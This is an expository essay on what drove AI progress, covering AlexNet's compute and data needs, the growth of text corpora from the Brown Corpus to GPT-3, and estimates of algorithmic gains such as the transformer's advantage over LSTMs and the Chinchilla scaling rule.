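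That understates how much the new ideas mattered, because Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no error figures for the ones they seem to have needed most. Without dropout, the network overfitted badly, fitting its training images far better than new ones. It also overfitted without a procedure that cut random patches from each picture and flipped some of them. The researchers ranked rectified linear units as the most important feature of the design, and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older activation functions.

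Nearly all of these ideas made better use of a scarce input. Rectified linear units saved computing time. Dropout and the altered images made it possible to train the network on 1.2 million examples, when it would otherwise have needed more, though dropout roughly doubled the training time. The team split the network across two cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory. They also wrote their own GPU code for convolution and released it, so later teams did not have to write their own.

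A smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, also helped. It contains small images in ten categories. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, trace it to a 2008 summer school where graduate students labelled the images under the supervision of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair. They argue that researchers could refine designs like AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with little computing power before trying them on ImageNet. Much of their evidence comes from interviews and citation counts, which cannot establish that AlexNet depended on CIFAR-10. But Krizhevsky and colleagues did use the dataset to measure how quickly networks with rectified linear units trained and to check their method of scaling outputs.

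### AlexNet on a 1990s workstation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training compute at $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. They estimate training compute by counting operations:

$$\text{training compute} = 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{passes through the data} \times \text{images}$$

The factor of three is there because the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. With 90 passes through 1.28 million images, the total implies about 1.4 billion operations to run the network forward on one image. (The rule of six operations per connection would give less than a tenth of the total, because a convolutional network uses each filter weight at many positions in the picture.)

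If a good workstation of the late 1990s sustained 100 million operations per second on this kind of work, the training run would have taken $4.7 \times 10^{9}$ seconds, or about 150 years. That speed is an assumed round number, and real machines varied widely, but a machine ten times faster would still have needed 15 years. Researchers also have to train a network many times to get the design right, so even a one-year run would have been impractical.

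AlexNet's two cards averaged about a trillion operations per second, 10,000 times the rate of the assumed workstation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) puts the original Moore's law rate at a factor of 11 over seven years, which gives a factor of about 120 between 1998 and 2012. The remaining factor of about 80 would then come from using two parallel chips instead of one ordinary processor. This matches the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan's group had measured from one card, though the close match is partly luck because the workstation figure is a guess.

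A forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends. Someone in 1998 who knew that a 10,000-fold increase was necessary would have expected it in about 2025 if they had extended the Moore's law rate. Cireşan's group quoted a faster growth rate for computing power per euro, 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, which gives a date between 2011 and 2018. Both forecasts, like the one for 1995, rely on a requirement that nobody knew at the time.

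Besides computing power, earlier researchers lacked enough training images. PASCAL VOC, the main recognition contest before ImageNet, still had fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. Without measures to prevent it, AlexNet overfitted even on 1.2 million images, so a network of that size would very probably have failed on a set 60 times smaller. A laboratory in the 1990s with a powerful enough supercomputer would have had no suitable dataset for training such a network.

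### The Toronto team's explanation and forecast

In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that backpropagation disappointed people in the 1980s because deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation" to do well. They call ImageNet the essential missing ingredient.

The winners made this judgment in hindsight, and it leaves out the errors of method that Hinton's lecture slides had also blamed. Even the reprint repeats the original statement that such large networks would not have been feasible without rectified linear units. More accurately, the shortages of data and computing power were far too large for any improvement in method to make up for at the time. A sixfold gain in training speed would have cut the 150 years only to 25.

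The 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues is useful to forecasters because it contains a prediction. They wrote that their experiments suggested the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They had some evidence for this. Larger networks and longer training had helped so far, and a network first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one without that training, although the better network also had an extra layer.

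Results improved quickly. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers ended the contest. Li and Deng cite a human error rate of 5.1% on the same task, from a test that Andrej Karpathy described in 2014. The prediction of improvement was correct, but it included no date or amount, so it could hardly have been wrong. It also included a claim about causes, that better chips and more data would be enough.

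### How much later ideas contributed

Bigger datasets explain almost none of the improvement up to 2014. The contest's training set had 1,281,167 images in both 2012 and 2014, and teams competing on the contest's own data could not use other images. The reprint credits the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

To measure the technical advances, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known networks published between 2012 and 2019 and counted how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made each operation 11 times cheaper over the same seven years. The 2019 network needed about four passes through the data instead of AlexNet's 90, and each pass took half as much arithmetic.

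They attribute the gain to several ideas. Residual connections let a signal skip layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Batch normalisation keeps each layer's outputs in a steady range. Some networks left out many connections, and others came from automated searches through possible designs.

The factor of 44 depends on how progress is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and counting only those would lower the factor to 30. But the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any gains AlexNet made over its predecessors, which Hernandez and Brown think may have been a larger step. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result varies with the accuracy chosen as the target. In their own model, the compute needed to get 60% of images right on the first guess halves about every eight months, while the compute needed to get 88% right halves in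 less than a month.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to published results for more than a hundred networks. The share of images that a network gets right on its first guess, $P$, is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ rises with the logarithm of training compute, and $D$ rises with the logarithm of the number of images. Both also rise with the year of publication, which is a proxy for better methods. Because the formula multiplies $C$ and $D$, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

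Their central estimates allow a rough test of the 2012 prediction. The formula gives AlexNet an accuracy of 61%, close to the 59% that a single network achieved. With the methods of 2012, ten times as much compute would have raised it to 66%, and ten times as much data to 62%. Three years of improvements in methods, with no more compute or data, would have raised it to 69%.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the actual improvements came from better methods, compute and data. Each input's share depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so they averaged over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner's design, they attribute 65% of the gain to better methods and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger later network trained on more images, they attribute 42% to methods, 44% to compute and 15% to data.

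These percentages are imprecise. The 95% range for how often better methods doubled effective compute is from every four months to every 25 months. The formula also treats a better method as equivalent to extra compute, so it can't represent ideas that work only on a large scale, though such ideas exist. When Karpathy tried a miniature version of a newer type of network with the computing budget of 1989, it did worse than LeCun's design. Some of the gains attributed to better methods may therefore have been impossible without larger computing budgets.

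Both studies cover older systems, and neither gives a rate for current ones. For the years after 2012, both show that waiting for faster chips and larger datasets was not enough. The Toronto team was right that progress would be rapid and that faster chips would contribute. But a forecaster who took the team's sentence literally, and assumed that nobody would improve on AlexNet's design, would have expected much slower progress than the contest showed by 2015.

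## Next-word prediction and the text of the internet

ImageNet needed 49,000 paid workers to label what each photograph showed. A program that learns to predict the next word of a text needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. Modern language models do most of their learning this way, in a first and broadest stage of training called pretraining. Long before these models existed, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated English as a process in which the probability of each letter or word depends on the ones before it.

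### How predictable English is

Shannon used ordinary books to produce samples of such a process. He opened one at random and picked a word, turned to another page, read until he met the same word, and wrote down the next word. Repeating this gave a string in which each pair of neighbouring words was plausible. One stretch ran "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He thought it would be interesting to go further, but "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

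Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people as the predictors. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 letters right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginning of a word or syllable. In another test, given the previous 100 letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

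Shannon then converted such scores into bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits. He calculated that with 100 letters of context, English carries only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, which makes it roughly 75% redundant. The samples were small and the bounds are rough. The bounds gave an idea of how well a machine might predict English, but not of how much text or computing power it would need.

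### Predicting a word by counting

The simplest way to predict words is to count them. In the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", the word "the" occurs three times, followed twice by "cat" and once by "mat". This gives

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad P(\text{mat} \mid \text{the}) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The usual measure of error is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The error is 0.58 bits if the next word is "cat" and 1.58 bits if it is "mat". If the next word is "dog", the error is infinite, because the model gave that word a probability of zero.

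Models that count sequences of words in this way are called n-gram models. They need a lot of text, because most reasonable sequences are rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ different five-word sequences, far more than anyone could collect. When a sequence does not appear in the training text, the model uses the counts for a shorter one.

A neural network trained on the same task calculates the probabilities from its weights instead. Since "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, what the network learns about one can carry over to the other. The network therefore learns more from each sentence, but it needs far more arithmetic than counting does.

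### From one million words to two trillion

For decades, researchers worked with small, hand-prepared collections of text. The Brown Corpus, from the 1960s, contains one million words. By 2001 there were hundreds of billions of words online, yet researchers still developed and compared most of their methods on a million words or fewer.

Banko and Brill (2001) were trying to improve a grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on better algorithms or just use more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they studied the task of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the correct choices, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They trained four existing methods on up to one billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested them on newspaper text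 from a source not used in training.

All four methods, including a very simple one that looked only at the word before and the word after, kept improving up to a billion words. They gained roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. Banko and Brill also had three of the methods vote, a popular way to raise accuracy. Voting helped when the training text was small but did worse than the best single method on the largest sets, so researchers who had tested it only on small collections would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones. Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into enlarging its collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

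Google had the web pages and the data centres to go further. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced counts of word sequences from just over one trillion words of public web pages. Such models had usually learned from a few billion words at most. They published every five-word sequence that occurred at least 40 times, about 1.2 billion of them, on six DVDs.

The company used these models for translation. A translation system of the time had two main parts. One judged whether an English sentence matched the French original, and learned from documents that exist in both languages. The other judged whether the sentence was good English, and could learn from any English text. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained the second part on up to two trillion tokens. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation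 mark.)

To handle that much text, Brants and colleagues used a deliberately crude method they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence of words had never occurred, the program took the frequency of a shorter one and multiplied it by a penalty. They found that, as the amount of text grew, the method's quality approached that of a much more careful one.

### Text that nobody wrote for AI

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira explain why machine translation and speech recognition had advanced faster than tasks that look easier. People translate news reports and caption television programmes every day because others need the translations and captions, and this work produces huge numbers of worked examples. Hardly anybody needs diagrams of sentences' grammar, so a researcher who wants a million has to pay experts to draw them.

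Web text is also a by-product, since the people who wrote or uploaded it wanted to inform, sell or entertain. Norvig writes in *Natural Language Corpus Data* that the trillion words include spelling mistakes and jokes about cats, but also the collected works of Dickens and Austen. A forecaster in 2000 who looked only at datasets made for AI research would have missed the most important one, web text, though the growth of the web was easy to see.

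Halevy and colleagues were right about the value of this text but wrong about the best way to use it. They wrote that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. They also advised against abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words, which they said were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Neural language models depend on such representations, which they learn for themselves. A forecaster who followed the article's advice on methods would have bet on n-grams.

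### The text was ready before the models

Google's copy of the web was private. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, crawls the web and gives its copies away, which eventually let other researchers work at a similar scale. Much of what it collects is repetitive or barely readable. OpenAI therefore used existing votes on the discussion site Reddit as a free filter for the training data of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, including only pages that users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three.

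For GPT-3's training data in 2020, OpenAI trained a program to recognise Common Crawl pages that resembled good writing, and combined those pages with smaller sources.

| Source of GPT-3's text | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit, enlarged set | 19 billion | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% |
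| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The smaller sources had more influence than their size suggests. Training went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

The growth of these collections is not a steady climb.

| Year | Text | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Brown Corpus | 1 million words |
| 2001 | Banko and Brill's experiment | 1 billion words |
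| 2006 | Google's published counts | 1 trillion words |
| 2007 | Google's translation models | up to 2 trillion tokens |
| 2019 | Public imitation of GPT-2's text | 9 billion tokens |
| 2020 | Text used to train GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens |

Google's 2007 translation models learned from more than six times as much text as GPT-3 did in 2020, but they could not answer a question or write a paragraph. A shortage of text therefore can't have been what delayed capable language models. A forecaster who tracked only the amount of text would have expected them more than a decade too early.

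Most of the delay came from the amount of arithmetic a neural network needs. Counting takes a handful of operations per word. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per connection for every token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion connections, needed about a trillion operations per token and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ in total. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 would have taken about 10,000 years to do this. The transformer, a newer network design, also helped because it makes better use of large amounts of computing power than the older LSTM.

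### Crossing old and new text with old and new methods

From 2019 on, both the text and the methods improved, and results from finished models don't show which improvement helped more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections run from OpenWebText, the imitation of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web. They then trained new models on combinations of the two, including the 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse.

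They used five computing budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. The largest budget is about 20 times what AlexNet used. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing prediction error would have been unfair, since some collections are easier to predict than others.

At the largest budget, six years of better text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These factors are called compute-equivalent gains.

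Newer collections did not always do better. The Pile, which mixes web pages with medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests are in ordinary web English, so The Pile's breadth doesn't improve its score. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming or law, so the 12-fold figure depends partly on the tests.

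### Were text and methods complements?

If text and methods were strong complements, a better recipe would help much more with good text than with bad. Patel and Han looked for this effect across all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at a budget of $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. They fitted a formula that gives each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and adds the two. It accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes random noise, which could be considerable because they trained each combination only once.

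That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. If recipes and collections each had quality levels from 1 to 7, and a strict bottleneck made every score equal to the lower of the two levels, the adding formula would still account for 79% of the variation.

Patel and Han found that moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 recipe and text gave a combined gain of 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains were 12-fold and 3.7-fold, which multiply to 44-fold. If better recipes and better text were strong complements, the combined gain should have been more than 44-fold. It was about a third of that, so the two seem to have been partial substitutes at this scale, possibly because both helped small models with the same weaknesses.

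This does not carry over easily to large models. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP does best with about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection has 9 billion, so probably no model ran short of text. The experiment compared text of different quality but did not test the effect of having too little text.

Patel and Han also think that tests on small models understate the value of better recipes. Training a very large model can fail because its calculations become unstable or it runs out of memory, and much research on methods has aimed to prevent this. Small models rarely have these problems, so they gain little from the solutions. Better text, however, may help small models most, because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model can absorb a lot of poor text without much harm. Both effects would make the true ratio at the frontier less favourable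 to data than 12 to 3.7. The experiment also left out synthetic text, written by other models, and text that companies commission from experts.

### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly better data?

The result fits a prediction by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Forecasters commonly divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", a label for everything else. Millidge argued in 2025 that much of this remainder is better data. One example was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but does far better on tests. Millidge attributed almost all of the difference to a larger set of training text that was much closer to what the tests measure. To test this, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, and predicted that the data would matter more. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment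 on a small scale and found that the data did matter more.

The main rival explanation is that a few changes in method become more valuable as models grow. The research group Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right, and cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's team attributed a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in method. An earlier estimate had put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which would leave a factor of only about three for better data and everything else.

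However, Gundlach's group measured how well models predict a given body of text. Better training data may greatly improve a model's answers to test questions without improving its prediction score much, so the two results don't contradict each other. The 7,000-fold figure also relies on extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. One of the two changes that contributed most was training models on more text relative to their size, which is hard to classify as purely algorithmic.

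Another reason Epoch AI doubts Millidge's explanation is that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on the output of stronger models, and still found very fast progress. But models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. This supports Millidge's explanation, because changes that help only at larger scale can't easily account for it.

Another difficulty is that "data" here includes much of what most people would call ideas. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same Common Crawl pages. The later ones are better largely because researchers had learned how to choose pages, for instance by training a program to pick out those that improve a model. Forecasters would not have foreseen this improvement by tracking only the number of words on the web or new network designs.

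### The supply of human-written text in late 2026

People write web text for their own purposes, so they don't write more when AI developers need more. Patel and Han similarly argue that selecting data from a fixed stock has limits. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 1,000 times what GPT-3 used. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued.

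Late 2026 falls inside that window, but developers rarely publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how much is left. Some experts think the good text ran out earlier. Mihai reports in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* that the computer scientist Alexei Efros told journalists at the 2024 Heidelberg Laureate Forum that "we have already run out" of text, though not of images or video. Running short of new web text has not stopped models from improving since then.

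Patel and Han note that training dozens of times on only the best pages works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers also want more text because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one. Some leading models have been trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as would minimise the cost of training.

Synthetic text is the obvious substitute, and leading developers use it widely. It clearly works for passing on abilities that some model already has. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train, though that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT first. Learning from a stronger model reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but doesn't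 by itself produce a higher level.

Banko and Brill found a related problem in 2001. They trained ten versions of a program on one million words with correct answers, let them label more text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of this text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion words of correct examples instead, it reached 98.8%. They suspected that the examples all ten versions agreed on were not typical, and that this bias eventually outweighed the benefit of having more of them. The methods of 2026 are very different, and developers can check some kinds of synthetic text, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Patel and Han had no particular reason to think that the gains from synthetic text are limited, but they called whether such a limit exists a crucial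 question that their experiment did not address.

Developers also pay people to write what the web lacks. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies such material, had revenue of over $1 billion. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for AI agents. Unlike the supply of web text, this supply grows when developers pay for more.

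## The transformer and the computing power that revealed its value

In 2017 the standard neural network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997 that reads one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer outperformed the LSTM from the start, but its advantage was probably several times smaller at the scale of 2017 than it later became.

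### Reading in sequence and reading all at once

An LSTM carries a running summary of the text so far, a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each new token it computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the summary after reading it. The program needs $h_{99}$ before it can start on $h_{100}$, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors the chip has. Backpropagation then has to go through the same steps in reverse. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Developers can keep the chip busier by training on many texts side by side, but when the texts are long, memory limits how many fit.

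A transformer has no running summary. In each layer, every position produces a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. The program compares each position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. For all positions together this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

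The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every pair of positions in a single matrix multiplication.

During training the whole text is already available, so the program can learn to predict every token at the same time. It sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens then provides 1,000 training predictions in one pass, and the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers instead of the length of the text. A finished transformer still writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last. However, the work of comparing all pairs of tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

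Attention also connects any two positions directly, whereas in an LSTM, information from an early word has to survive every update in between. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

### Chips for large matrix multiplications

Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), a neural network chip built around a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, shows how badly an LSTM could fit such hardware. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip reached full speed only if a program did about 1,350 operations for every byte of weights it fetched from memory. Google's two main LSTMs did 64 and 96. They ran at 3.7 and 2.8 trillion operations per second on a chip capable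 of 92 trillion, while one convolutional network reached 86 trillion. LSTMs made up 29% of the work on these chips and convolutional networks only 5%.

These measurements are for trained networks that had to answer users within milliseconds. Simple networks without recurrence were slow too, so reading in sequence was not the only problem. But the measurements show that programs run more efficiently on such chips when they use each weight many times each time they fetch it. A transformer does this in training because it applies the same weights to every position of the text at once.

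This fit was partly deliberate. Vaswani and colleagues considered two methods of scoring queries against keys, both of which need similar amounts of computation in theory. They chose the one that runs as ordinary matrix multiplication because highly optimised code for that already existed.

### The first results

The team tested the transformer on translation, using eight Nvidia GPUs. The table gives results for English to German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and a higher score is better.

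| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM-based system | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.4 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, small version | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

The small version trained for 12 hours and beat the LSTM-based system with a seventh of the compute. On English to French, it scored 38.1 against that system's 39.9, but used about a fortieth of the compute. The large version scored 41.8. Readers of the paper in 2017 could see that the transformer was an improvement, but it was much harder to predict how that improvement would change with a thousand times more compute.

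### How a gain can depend on scale

The usual measure of such an improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to match it.

Suppose that with compute $C$ the old method has an error of $aC^{-p}$ and the new one an error of $bC^{-q}$. (Error here means the part above a floor that no method can get below, because text is never fully predictable.) To match the old method, the new one needs an amount of compute $C'$ for which

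$$b\,C'^{-q} = a\,C^{-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,p/q}$$

and the gain is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If $q$ equals $p$, the exponent of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If $q$ is greater than $p$, the new method's error falls faster, and the gain grows with compute as long as both formulas hold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted both curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their 2026 revision, the LSTM has $a = 39.7$ and $p = 0.067$, and a modern transformer has $b = 86.2$ and $q = 0.093$. With these values, the formula gives a gain of about $0.00024 \times C^{0.28}$, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

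| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{17}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 14 |
| $10^{19}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 49 |
| $10^{21}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 178 |
| $10^{23}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 645 |

By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTM in the experiments used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the last three rows are extrapolation.

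### What the experiments measured

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times larger than the largest of these models. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements made after 2017.

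In separate tests on a transformer of 3.6 million weights, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time. No single change gave a twofold gain. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold, for instance, and a better activation function 1.17-fold. The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the individual gains. By that product, the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing a part from a system built around it does more damage than the part's absence did in the older system, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

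The 7.9-fold advantage is for a fairly high error, which a transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP. At a lower error, the advantage was 29-fold. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs several times $10^{17}$ FLOP to reach that lower error, so even the 29-fold figure seems to extrapolate the LSTM's curve slightly. The retro transformer's error fell almost as steeply as the modern one's, with an exponent of 0.089 compared with 0.093, so most of the change in slope came with the transformer itself rather than with later refinements.

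Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352-fold at the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP typical in 2023. The 352-fold figure is for a transformer whose developers split their compute between model size and data using a rule that turned out to be wrong.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

A developer with fixed compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion weights and fitted scaling laws, formulas for how error falls as compute, data or model size grows. They concluded that, for an amount of compute $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. With 100 times more compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much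 text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow about equally, so with a hundred times more computing power, both would increase roughly tenfold. The Chinchilla rule, named after a model the team trained, recommends about 20 training tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier Kaplan rule partly to the small models used to derive it and to leaving the weights that turn tokens into numbers out of the count.

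Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the mistake wasted, assuming that the Chinchilla rule is correct. Their formula gives almost no waste at $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 20% at $10^{20}$, and 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. Finding it also required many expensive runs.

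The estimated gains at the 2023 budget are as follows.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the Kaplan rule | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All other changes in method counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The rounded factors multiply to slightly more than the total. An earlier version of the paper put the total at nearly 7,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the changes together come to about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

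The estimate for the last category may be too low. It includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites studies that estimated this gain at 7-fold or even 20-fold at large compute budgets and found that it, too, grows with compute. The total also leaves out better training data.

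### The estimate of 22,000-fold

The paper set out to explain a larger number from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an added term for the year of publication. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000-fold. (Halving exactly every eight months would give about 12,000-fold, so the total is sensitive to small differences in the rate.)

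Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some methods might help only at large scale. Their main formula could not represent such methods. They added a term for the transformer that lowered error by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7.

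A formula that attributes algorithmic progress to the passage of time can mistake growth in compute for new ideas. The blog post on algorithmic progress gives an example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, only because models are bigger. The formula would count this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody invented anything in between. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of baseline. The same series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

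Another objection, which Whitfill (2025) raises in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some have better methods, and this may affect how much data and compute they choose to use. If developers with better methods can get good results with less data, data will look less useful than it is, and the formula will attribute too much progress to the passing of time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the bias runs the other way.

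Experiments that hold the method fixed suggest that the bias overstates progress. In these experiments, error falls with data to the power 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill therefore suggests that Ho and colleagues' rate of progress is about nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce the whole 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, since $22{,}000^{1/9} \approx 3$. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain, 7.9-fold, directly on tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill also cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

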